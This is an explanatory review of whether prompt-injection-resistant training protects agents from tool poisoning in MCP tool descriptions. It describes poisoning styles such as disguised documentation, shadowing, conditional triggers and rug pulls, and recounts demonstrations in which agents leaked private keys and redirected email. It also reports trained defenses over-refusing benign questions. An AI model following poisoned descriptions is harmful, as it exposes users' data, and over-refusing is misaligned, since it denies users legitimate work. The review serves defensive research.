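# Does training against prompt injection protect models from unfamiliar kinds of tool poisoning?

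## Poisoned tool descriptions and the training meant to resist them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it take actions such as opening a file, searching a mailbox or making a payment. The model learns what a tool does and how to call it from the tool description, a short text that the tool's provider writes. Providers are often strangers to the user, and a dishonest one can put instructions for the model into the description. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It is one kind of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material a model reads in order to make it act against its user or operator.

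One defense developers use is injection-resistant training, in which they fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to stop following injected instructions. The examples cover a few attack styles, but attackers can use many others. How far the resistance extends beyond the trained styles depends on whether the model learned to recognize familiar attack patterns or learned something closer to a rule about which sources may give it instructions.

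### From the server to the model

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for outside programs, called servers, to offer tools to agents. About a year later, one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The application the user sees, such as a chat window or a code editor, is the host, and the part of the host that maintains the connection to a server is the client.

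Suppose a server offers a single tool that reads files. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool. The entry includes a name, a description and an input schema, which formally lists the tool's arguments. Here the name might be `read_file`, the description might be "Returns the contents of a file", and the schema might list one argument, `path`, for the file's location. The first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2024), had the same three fields, so poisoning has been possible since then.

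Now the user asks the agent to summarize a project report. In *MCP Tools*, Beretta, Carlock and Pease divide what happens next into ten steps. At the third step, the client sends the model the user's request along with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call that names `read_file` and fills in `path`. Some clients then ask the user to approve the call. The server doesn't run the tool until the seventh step. The result then goes back to the model, which writes the summary.

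The model reads a tool's description before any tool has run, because it uses the description to choose a tool and fill in the arguments. For this reason, *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) classes names, descriptions and schemas together as "pre-execution artifacts". According to *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the host collects the definitions of all registered tools and writes them into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The descriptions, the user's request and the tools' results then form one continuous sequence of text, with no firm border between instructions and everything else. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol does not check the wording of the main description or of the smaller descriptions nested inside the schema, which the model also reads.

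Dai and colleagues illustrate poisoning with such a file reader. The report contains no malicious text, the user's request is ordinary, and the tool's code is unchanged. Only the tool's description has changed, and it leads the model to put a different file's location into `path`. The tool then works as designed but reads the wrong file. In a conventional prompt injection, the malicious text would be in the report, and the model would read it only after opening the file.

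### The April 2025 disclosure

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reported two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In one, the researchers connected a tool that supposedly added two numbers, but its description also contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor's agent followed them and sent the server a configuration file and the user's private login keys. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog box hid the contents of the argument.

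The other experiment used two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one provided another fake addition tool, whose description contained instructions for using the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the fake tool.

Two demonstrations on one editor, Cursor, show that the attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often it works. They also show that it is practical because the model sees the whole description, while the user usually sees a simplified version. Other clients had this gap too. Huang and colleagues tested seven against tool poisoning and found that five had no way to check the text of descriptions before passing it on.

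### Attack styles

The same redirected `path` can have several causes, and the differences matter because a model may have been trained on only one of them.

The plainest style is the explicit command. The description orders the model to do something, in this case to use a particular file location whatever the user asks for, often with capital letters or dire warnings. Both of Invariant's demonstrations used this style.

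An attacker can get the same effect as a command by rewording it as documentation. The attacker's file location then appears as an ordinary fact about how the tool works, like many in real documentation. Such text can be short. The poisoned descriptions that Dai and colleagues tested average 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those from one older method have a median of 304.

Attackers can write the instruction in a form that a human reviewer is unlikely to read, such as encoded text or a language the reviewer does not know. Beretta and colleagues describe computer encodings that a model can decode, and characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model.

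In shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the model uses another. For example, a second server might offer a daily quotation tool whose description redirects the `path` argument of the file reader. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPXKIT* that the user never has to ask for a quotation, because the description influences the model without any call to the tool.

A conditional trigger makes the injected instruction apply only when a stated condition holds. The file reader might work normally until someone requests a file with "invoice" in its name, so a test without such a request won't detect the attack. Styles can also be combined. Beretta and colleagues give the example of a quotation tool whose description takes effect when the model calls a payment tool, which makes it both conditional and a case of shadowing.

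In a change after approval, often called a rug pull, the attacker first offers a harmless description, then replaces it with a poisoned one in any of the styles above once the user has accepted the tool. The protocol has to allow changes because honest tools change too. A server's list of tools may vary over time, and servers that support change notices should send them to clients that have subscribed. Since the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every list must also include a hint about how long the client can treat its copy as fresh. Neither the notice nor the hint shows whether an update is honest or malicious.

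### How developers train for resistance

The main open training methods come from overlapping groups of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies an old principle of computer security, that commands and data should be kept separate. It puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data in two marked sections and removes from the data anything that could pass for a section marker. It then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean examples, where the only instruction is in the prompt, and attacked examples, where the data contains an extra instruction. The model learns to follow the prompt and to answer as though the extra instruction were not there.

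*SecAlign* (2024) introduced preference optimization as a defense, training the model on pairs of responses so that it learns to prefer the better one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) refined this method for agents in *Meta-SecAlign*.

1. The researchers take an ordinary task from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. In their illustration the instruction is to provide a recipe for a dish, and the data is the word "Omelette."
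2. They draw a second task at random and insert its instruction into the data of the first. Next to the omelette there is now a question about the origins of yoga.
3. The model, still undefended, writes two answers: one to the recipe request with no injection present, and one to the yoga question by itself.
4. They train the model so that, when it sees the recipe request with the yoga question inserted, it favors the recipe over the answer about yoga. The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the relative probability of the two answers while holding the model near its starting point.

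The full set has 19,157 such pairs. The inserted instruction is at the end of the data in 45% of them and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% are completion attacks, which place a fake answer in the data to make the original task look finished, then add a new instruction.

The injections are split evenly between beginning and end because an earlier recipe put them only at the end, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents with tools, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the earlier recipe completed 15.5% of the tasks. Splitting the injections between the two positions raised this to 84.5% and left the model's resistance to attack about the same. The model had learned to rely on a sentence's position, a surface pattern that correlated with attacks in the training data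 but didn't make them attacks. The researchers noticed this shortcut because it hurt the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and a shortcut without that effect would be harder to spot.

The instructions inserted into the training data are harmless, unrelated to the user's task, and openly phrased as requests. No template encodes them, ties them to a condition, or disguises them as documentation. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly describes the data behind StruQ and SecAlign as dominated by conflicting instructions, attempts to override the system, and tampering with separators.

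Meta-SecAlign's training data also contains no tool descriptions. Every injection in it sits in a section labeled as untrusted input. The list of available tools belongs to the system prompt, which Chen and colleagues treat as trusted, and their threat model excludes attackers who can alter trusted messages. A poisoned tool description violates that assumption because it puts the attacker's text in the part of the input whose instructions the model has been trained to follow.

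### Measuring success

Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a poisoned description redirects `path` in 30 of 200 file requests, the rate is 15%. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign count an attack as successful when the model carries out the injected instruction, even if it also completes the original task.

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare because tests can differ in what they count as success and how many attempts they allow. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, injections diverted the undefended Llama model at some point in 20.2% of cases, but the model finished the attacker's task in only 2.4%. For one of Meta-SecAlign's tests, the researchers tried six versions of each attack and counted a success if any worked. Some later studies allow hundreds of tries.

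A low attack success rate can also mean that the model completes few tasks of any kind. The Llama model with the older SecAlign training had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, but it completed only 6.2% of the tasks without an attack.

### What a test can hold out

Researchers who report that a model resists "unseen" attacks can mean at least five different things by "unseen". The table lists them for the file reader.

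| What the test holds out | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| The example | An order to open a different file, in one tool's description | The same order in another tool's description |
| The wording | That order | A sentence of documentation with the same effect |
| The attack-generating method | Descriptions that people wrote by hand | Descriptions that a program found by automatic search |
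| The attacker's goal | Descriptions that redirect a file location | Descriptions that redirect a payment |
| The channel | An order inside a file that the tool returns | The same order inside the tool's description |

Passing the test in one row does not mean a model will pass the next, because a model could pass each test through a habit that fails another. A model that had memorized one sentence would resist it in every tool's description but obey a paraphrase. A model wary of all orders could still accept a false statement of fact about `path`. One that had learned to refuse redirected file locations might allow a redirected payment, and one that ignored every instruction in retrieved files might still trust a tool description. The changes in the rows are also not cumulative, since a test can change the channel and keep the exact wording used in training.

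Published tests often differ less from the training data than their labels suggest. *LocalAlign* (2026) separates test sets that resemble its training data from six that it calls out-of-distribution, including questions about Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. That label refers to the datasets, and the hand-written attacks in the evaluation are standard ones, such as a direct instruction or a fake completion. A good score against them therefore shows mainly that the model still resists attacks when the task changes.

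Meta-SecAlign's evaluation includes orders to ignore previous instructions, which the training mix lacks, and its completion attacks use different fake separators from those in training. The attacker's goal is to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. Hand-written attacks succeeded in 95.7% of 208 cases against the undefended Llama model and in 0.5% against the trained one. Chen and colleagues then kept the same cases and goal but used a program that searches for effective attack text with access to the model's internal weights. The success rate against the trained model rose to 47.1%.

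StruQ shows the same pattern. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, while two automatic methods absent from its training reached 9% and 58%. These jumps don't prove memorization, because the automatic attacks are stronger as well as unfamiliar, and a model that had learned a sound but imperfect rule could also fail against them. But the results do show that a score on hand-written attacks can't be used to estimate how well a defense handles other kinds. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs many defenses on many benchmarks, likewise found that defenses that work on some benchmarks often fail on others.

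A cleaner test of novelty is to withhold one family of attacks at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this with four families, excluding each in turn from training and validation and then testing on that family alone. The detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, it is a separate program, not a model trained to resist attacks. All four families also aim to extract an application's confidential instructions, so the experiment doesn't test attacks with an unfamiliar goal.

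There is encouraging evidence that the training still helps when the attacker's goal changes. Meta-SecAlign trains on stray questions like the one about yoga, whereas in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents, the attacker wants an unauthorized tool call. Training lowered the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent. In both tests, the researchers repeated the user's request after the tool's output for trained and untrained models alike, which helps by itself. The resistance clearly extended beyond the trained goals, but the malicious text still arrived as retrieved data, in the section marked untrusted, and still called for an action separate from the user's own. The poisoned file reader involves no separate action. The model reads a file, as the user wished, and only the value of one argument is wrong.

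None of these experiments changes the channel that carries the attack, and changing it also changes the right behavior. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind this line of training: the agent knows which inputs it can trust and should follow no instructions from the others. Its definition excludes cases where the agent must work out which inputs to trust, or where it should follow instructions in the data because they agree with the user's request. A poisoned tool description can't be treated as wholly trusted or wholly untrusted, because the model must follow the part that explains how to fill in `path` to read files at all, but refuse the part that substitutes a file the user never named.

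## The view that training teaches models to recognize familiar attacks

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present two rival hypotheses about what injection-resistant training teaches a model. Both concern roles, the labeled parts of the input that belong to the operator (the system prompt), the user or a tool. Under Hypothesis A, the model learns to tell the roles apart and respond to each accordingly, so it would ignore an injected instruction because the source has no authority to give it. Under Hypothesis B, the model learns to react in a set way to certain patterns, whichever role contains them, so it might ignore the instruction only because the text resembles attacks in its training data.

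The usual tests can't distinguish between the hypotheses because researchers put attacks only in the untrusted part of the input, in both training and testing. A model that ignores every instruction in the untrusted part would get a perfect score, but so would a model that rejects any text resembling an attack, wherever it appears. Testing with newly worded attacks doesn't solve this, since the second model may have learned a fairly broad idea of what attacks look like. The two models behave differently only when a test puts attack-like text in the trusted part or an innocent-looking instruction in the untrusted part.

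### Moving the override text

Wang and colleagues ran a test with attack-like text in the system prompt, which their experiments treat as trusted. They treat the user's message as untrusted, as with a public chatbot whose operator can't vouch for its users. They wrote 50 cases in ten domains, including finance, law and health care. In each case, the system prompt gives the model a job and the exact words to use when refusing certain requests. A financial bot, for example, may offer general tips but must decline to recommend particular investments. The user then asks whether to put $10,000 into Tesla or cryptocurrency.

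The researchers made two versions of each case by adding a sentence that told the model to disregard its constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt. They gave both versions to GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning it on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a training scheme that ranks instructions by their source.

Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the override was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system prompt. Afterward it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Whoever writes a system prompt has the authority to lift a restriction that the system prompt imposed, so a model that attends to sources has some reason to comply when the override appears there. The original model did so about a quarter of the time, but the training nearly eliminated this difference in how it treated the two sources.

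Hypothesis B predicts this result, but it isn't the only explanation. A system prompt that forbids something and then cancels the ban contradicts itself, and it's not obvious that a careful model should obey the cancellation. A model that had learned to hold to any stated restriction would also refuse about 99% of the time in both positions, even if it had memorized no attack wording. When refusal rates are this close to the maximum, the experiment can barely detect sensitivity to roles. Wang and colleagues also used a single override sentence, very close to the best-known attack phrase, on an old model they had tuned themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI's own hierarchy-trained models behave.

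### Training without any attacks

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,300 harmless examples, so the training data contained no attacks to memorize. In each example, the system prompt sets a task such as summarizing, translating or checking grammar, and the user's message can be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. In one, the system prompt asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model learns to reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question.

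The researchers then tested the model as a password checker, using attacks that players wrote for two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust. Extraction attacks are meant to make the model reveal its system prompt, and hijacking attacks are meant to make it grant access without the password. The table gives the share of attacks the model withstood.

| Stage of training | TensorTrust hijacking | TensorTrust extraction | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
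|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| After training on harmless examples | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| After adding swapped-role examples | 72% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

These results rule out the crudest form of Hypothesis B, in which the model learns a list of attack phrases from the fine-tuning data. That data contained no attacks, yet resistance on one set rose from 10% to 90%. However, the model had learned to identify instructions mainly by the type of task rather than by the role that held them. While examining the easier failures, the researchers noticed that a user could get past the password check by asking for a grammar check, a kind of task that resembled the system instructions in the training data. When they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message in their validation examples, the model's answers hardly changed.

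To block this shortcut, the researchers added training examples with the contents swapped, so that the same kind of task was sometimes an instruction and sometimes data. Resistance to extraction rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to hijacking from 33% to 72%. This is the most direct evidence that shortcuts matter for security, because removing one made a model resist many more real attacks.

The retrained model had another shortcut. It seemed to give special authority to whatever came nearest the start of the text and to treat everything after that, whether from the operator or the user, as roughly equal. When the researchers put a few general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant," before the main system instruction, the model's success against a simple test attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The same remarks did much less damage when they came after the instruction. To check that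 the cause was the instruction's distance from the start and not the meaning of the remarks, the researchers tried blank filler text and, separately, changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. Both changes made the model less likely to follow the system instruction.

More training examples can weaken this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues argue that such patching could continue indefinitely. Only a few marker tokens separate one role from the next, and models see little text in that format before fine-tuning. Other features also correlate with role in any finite set of examples. Training favors whichever feature is easiest to use, so when examples make one feature unreliable, the model learns to rely on another.

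They propose strengthening the true signal by leaving a large gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message, so that every token's position indicates its role. With the original harmless examples, this raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%. On Gemma-2-9b, a model of similar size, resistance to extraction rose from 70% to 92% and resistance to hijacking from 37% to 50%. The swapped examples, which they would class as a patch, did better than the gap on both tests with Llama. Their claim that patching never ends is plausible, but they extrapolate it from two shortcuts.

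### Harmless questions that trained models leave unanswered

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu, Ni and colleagues test whether the established defenses behave in similar ways. They gave benign text to versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign, varying one surface feature at a time.

Each prompt in the position test contained two unrelated exam questions. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science, 100 questions), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects, 1,204 questions) and AIME (competition mathematics, 30 problems). A refusal here means any case where no answer could be extracted, including silence and cut-off replies as well as explicit refusals. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

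| Model | GPQA, earlier question | GPQA, later question | MMLU, earlier question | MMLU, later question | AIME, earlier question | AIME, later question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 14 | 66 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 4 | 50 | 3.5 | 34 | 0 | 20 |
| Mistral, undefended | 24 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 14 | 34 | 2.4 | 62.2 | 0 | 40 |
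| Mistral with SecAlign | 6 | 74 | 1.1 | 89.6 | 0 | 33.3 |

The trained models usually answered the earlier question and often skipped the later one. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy on later questions was 62% without a defense and 5% with StruQ. Mistral's was 48.6% without a defense and 3.8% with SecAlign. The AIME results are weak evidence because there are so few problems and no model solved any of them. Li and colleagues also tried five MMLU questions per prompt on Mistral with StruQ, and its response rate dropped sharply from the second question onward. The paper describes the undefended results as coming from questions asked singly, so comparing a trained model with an undefended one may mix the effect of training with the effect of asking two questions at once. Comparing a trained model's results on earlier and later questions avoids this problem and shows the largest differences.

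In the trigger-word test, the models had to say whether each of 113 harmless prompts was an injection. Each prompt contained three words common in attacks. Llama wrongly flagged 8 prompts (7.1%) without a defense, 14 (12.4%) with StruQ and 18 (15.9%) with SecAlign. Mistral wrongly flagged 3 (2.7%) without a defense, 17 (15.0%) with StruQ and none with SecAlign.

On ordinary harmless prompts, Llama's false alarm rate was 2.2% undefended, 0.7% with StruQ and 0% with SecAlign. Mistral's rates were 0.9%, 11.0% and 0.1%. Mistral with StruQ therefore had a high false alarm rate even without the trigger words, which added only about four points. The effect of the trigger words is moderate on Llama and weak or absent on Mistral. The paper highlights a rise of nearly 50 points, from 9.1% to 58.5%, but that figure is for LakeraGuard, a separate program that screens prompts before a model sees them.

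The trigger-word results have other weaknesses. The prompts with and without trigger words came from different collections, so they differed in more than those words. The researchers also deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts and tested again, but only on the screening programs, where false alarms fell by 1 to 30 points. Labeling a prompt as an attack is also a different task from resisting an attack, and SecAlign doesn't train models to label prompts.

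The topic test, which is meant to show that defended models do worse on subjects absent from their defense training, is weaker still. On Llama, average accuracy over the three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. On Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. (The paper gives SecAlign's loss on Llama as 3.1 points, but its own averages differ by 9.2.) Li and colleagues did not divide the questions into familiar and unfamiliar topics, so we can't tell from these figures whether unfamiliarity caused the losses. The topic effect may also be the position effect counted again. The paper describes the inputs as single questions, yet averaging the accuracies from the two-question test reproduces five of the six figures to within a tenth of a point.

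### Was the skipped question trusted?

The argument therefore depends mostly on the position test, and the right interpretation of that test depends on which part of the input held the later question. If the question was in a section for untrusted data, a trained model that ignored it might have been behaving correctly.

For Llama, Li and colleagues put a request to answer both questions in the system prompt, the earlier question in the user section, and the later question in a section labeled "input." Meta-SecAlign's format reserves the input section for untrusted data. The *SecAlign* format for Llama has no input section, and keeps instructions in the system section and data in the user section. The later question was therefore not in a place meant for instructions in either format. The prompt also looks a lot like the omelette example from the training data, in which the model learns to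 leave a stray question about yoga unanswered.

Still, the model should have answered the later question, and one that distinguished sources well would have done so. The trusted system prompt had asked for both answers, which made the question material for an authorized task, like a document the user wants summarized. But like the injections in training, the question came last and in the untrusted section, so we can't tell from the Llama results whether the model reacted to the position or the label.

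On Mistral, the whole prompt, including both questions, went into one block of instructions, with none of it marked as data. The version with SecAlign still skipped 89.6% of the later MMLU questions, which shows a position effect on trusted text. But SecAlign's format for Mistral separates the instruction from the data with only a space. A model trained on that format has almost no visible border to learn from, so position may be the best cue it has. The result is weaker evidence about a model whose format marks the border clearly.

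### A larger model with clearly marked roles

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Heads of Security*. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on prompts in which every word was trusted. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the trained model scored 68.6% and the undefended Llama 67.8% when the prompt held only the question. They then put five worked examples before the question in the same message, which is a standard way to run such exams. The undefended model scored 56.3% and the trained model 16.1%. The trained model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. When each example had its own turn in the conversation, its score recovered to 54.0%, so it still had the knowledge and the failure depended on layout.

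Shilov and colleagues saw the same confusion in 100 three-turn conversations. Each turn had its own unrelated instruction, and one turn also included untrusted data. The undefended model followed 97% to 100% of the instructions throughout, while the trained model followed 43% of the second-turn instructions when the data was in that turn. In one conversation, the user first asked for a video title based on a description, and later asked how the programming languages Python and JavaScript differ. The model responded with video titles about Python and JavaScript. It had treated a trusted instruction as data for an earlier one, an error that a model that reliably distinguished roles would not make.

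Chen and colleagues designed this model's training to remove one shortcut, the habit of ignoring whatever instruction came last. The fixed model turned out to have a different shortcut. Wang and colleagues predicted this pattern of one shortcut replacing another.

Shilov and colleagues don't think such failures are inevitable. They expect more varied data, with longer conversations and several instructions per prompt, to help. Their own defense uses the same kind of training pairs but adjusts only how much attention the model pays to trusted and untrusted text, and it scored 54.8% on the exam with five examples. Narrow data evidently makes a shortcut available, but the training method affects whether the model learns it. Developers have also begun to plan for this problem. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) identifies refusing too much as a typical shortcut and tests for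 it with prompts in which the roles don't conflict.

### From false refusals to new attacks

These results show that trained models mishandle harmless text, which is a different error from obeying an unfamiliar attack. A model that skipped the last question in every prompt would be annoying to use, but it would also resist any attack that came last. A shortcut makes a model vulnerable only when an attack lacks the feature the model relies on. Neither the tests by Li and colleagues nor the exam and conversation tests on Meta-SecAlign included such an attack.

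*SecAlign* concludes the opposite, that its defense "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks." In its tests of automatically optimized attacks unlike anything in the training data, the strongest succeeded 8% of the time against Llama and 1% against Mistral, compared with 45% and 27% for StruQ. Memorized phrases can't explain these results, because the optimized text shares little wording with the training examples. A habit of distrusting the end of the data could explain them, because the injections were placed there in both training and testing. But that habit can't be the whole explanation, because Meta-SecAlign kept its resistance to hand-written attacks without it.

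Separate attack detectors give a rough measure of how much familiarity with a dataset can inflate a score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifiers' AUC, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary testing, where the training set included examples from every collection, than when an entire collection was held out. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features were specific to particular datasets. Detectors differ from models trained to resist attacks, but both learn from similar examples and can come to rely on details specific to those examples.

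The firmest claim that current defenses work by memorizing attacks comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They measured how four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters internally represent the source of a text, and found that writing style and position affected this representation more than the role label did. The measurements are good evidence that models perceive roles poorly, but the conclusion assumes that models can resist attacks only by perceiving roles or memorizing attacks. The start-of-text shortcut is a third way. It is a crude substitute for perceiving roles, but it can stop attacks that the model has never seen.

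Position doesn't always matter more than role, either. *IHDec* (2026) measured how strongly the system prompt and the user's message influence the start of a model's reply, then moved the system prompt to the end, next to the reply. Their relative influence still depended on role rather than position. The model had no special defense training, so the result doesn't rule out that trained models rely on position, but it does suggest that role labels provide a signal that training can use.

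There is therefore strong evidence that trained models use shortcuts, but only weak evidence that they resist attacks only by recognizing memorized wording. Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues used models of about the same size.

None of these experiments put an attack in a tool description. Even if Hypothesis A were completely true of a model, the model would still be vulnerable to the poisoned file reader. The host writes the tool's description into the system prompt, so a model that separated the roles perfectly would trust the attacker's text. Pattern recognition isn't tied to a role, so a model that had only learned what injected commands look like might refuse a blunt order in a description, even if its training data contained no tool descriptions. It would have far fewer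 signs of an attack to recognize if the attacker presented the false `path` as ordinary documentation. A start-of-text shortcut could make either kind of attack more dangerous, because tool descriptions come before the conversation, close to the part of the input that a model with this shortcut obeys most readily.

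## The view that training can teach a general rule about sources

OpenAI researchers have made the main case that a model can learn to rank the sources of its instructions by authority and apply that ranking to attacks it has never seen. On this view, developers don't need examples of every attack style, because once a model has learned that text from a web page never outranks the user's request, the wording of that text should matter little.

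### The first instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that several attacks share a cause, including prompt injection, the theft of system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training). The language models of the time gave text from strangers the same priority as instructions from an application's developer, which the paper compared to a computer running every program with full control of the machine. The proposed remedy gives the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then the output of tools.

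A model should still follow some instructions from lower-ranked sources. If the system message sets up a car sales bot, the model should obey a user who asks for answers in Spanish but not one who tells it to become a gardening helper. Wallace and colleagues call the first instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and generated training data for both kinds. For aligned instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to write the poem that the whole request would have produced. For misaligned instructions, they generally trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a tool's output as misaligned.

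Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and deliberately left out three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords from the system message, and injections in the output of any tool other than web browsing. The trained model resisted all three better than a comparison model trained without the hierarchy data. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, and they concluded that the model had "learned to internalize the instruction hierarchy."

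The jailbreak result only weakly supports that conclusion. The paper notes that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, so ranking sources often wouldn't help the model reject them. According to its appendix, the researchers also put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted position, where a rule about sources gives no reason to distrust them. The trained model also got worse at answering harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak wording. A general wariness of text that looks like a jailbreak would explain both the gain and the loss. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' later finding that a GPT-3.5 model trained on similar data refused an override sentence wherever it appeared.

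The result for tools is more convincing. After training only on injections in search results, the model also resisted injections in the output of other tools. However, the same attack-writing model produced both the training and test injections, so the style of attack may have been familiar even though the tools were new.

### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a training dataset. It uses a newer version of the hierarchy, with a developer level (for whoever builds the application) between the system and the user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three problems with simpler training. A model may break a rule because the rule was complicated, even if it knew which source to obey. A second model acting as judge may score answers wrongly. The model may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

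Guo and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who built the dataset, define the hierarchy in terms of sets of responses. The model starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks, beginning with the system. At each rank it keeps only the responses that the new instructions allow, unless that would leave none, in which case it ignores those instructions. If the system message requires JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for Spanish, the model can write Spanish text inside JSON. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response satisfies both, so the model keeps to JSON.

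The training has four steps.

1. A language model drafts a task, which consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. In one task, the instruction is to keep a four-digit PIN secret. The researchers discard tasks whose program misjudges sample answers and review the rest by hand.
2. During training, a second model fills the slot with a message meant to make the first model break its instruction. The attacking model sees how the current version of its target responds, so the attacks get harder as the target improves.
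3. The target writes several responses, and the program marks each one as a pass or a failure. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the passing responses more likely.
4. The researchers mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the model's other abilities.

Checking answers with a program avoids mistakes that a judge model can make even in simple cases. In one of the paper's examples, the system message asks for the label "positive," "negative" or "neutral," and a lower-ranked message asks for the first letter to be capitalized. The model correctly answered "positive," but the judge model scored the answer as a win for the attacker.

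The tasks also vary so that no single habit earns reward on all of them. Some impose one rule, some combine two to six, and others ask the model to find a fact in a message and report it in a strict format. Another group contains harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, such as a request for a made-up PIN when the real one is secret. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

### Results on attacks and tasks left out of training

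Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and named the result GPT-5 Mini-R. The training raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. That average combines tests close to the training data with tests far from it, so the individual results are more informative. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the right instruction.

| Test | What differed from training | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
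|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers who adapt | The attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| TensorTrust, user against developer | The source of the tasks, an online game | 76% | 91% |
| Conversations, user against system | The tasks | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations, developer against system | The tasks | 86% | 86% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | The tasks, with some attacks in tool outputs | 88% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal agent test | The tasks, with attacks in tool outputs | 44% | 100% |

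The paper reports twelve scores on hierarchy tests whose tasks came from outside the dataset. These scores average 88.9% before training and 94.8% after, a gain of about 6 points. The headline average rose by 10 points, probably in large part because it includes tests built from the training tasks.

The human attackers were 127 paid remote workers who could revise their attacks without limit. They shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given model on a given type of task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5 Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). A model that had only memorized the wording of attacks would probably have done worse against people who kept rewording them. But the workers attacked the same 19 types of task that the dataset contains, so GPT-5 Mini-R had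 been trained to defend these kinds of rules.

The score for conflicts between developer and system did not change. A model that had learned the whole order of authority should have improved there too, unless the remaining errors came from the grading. Judge models often graded the tests from outside the dataset.

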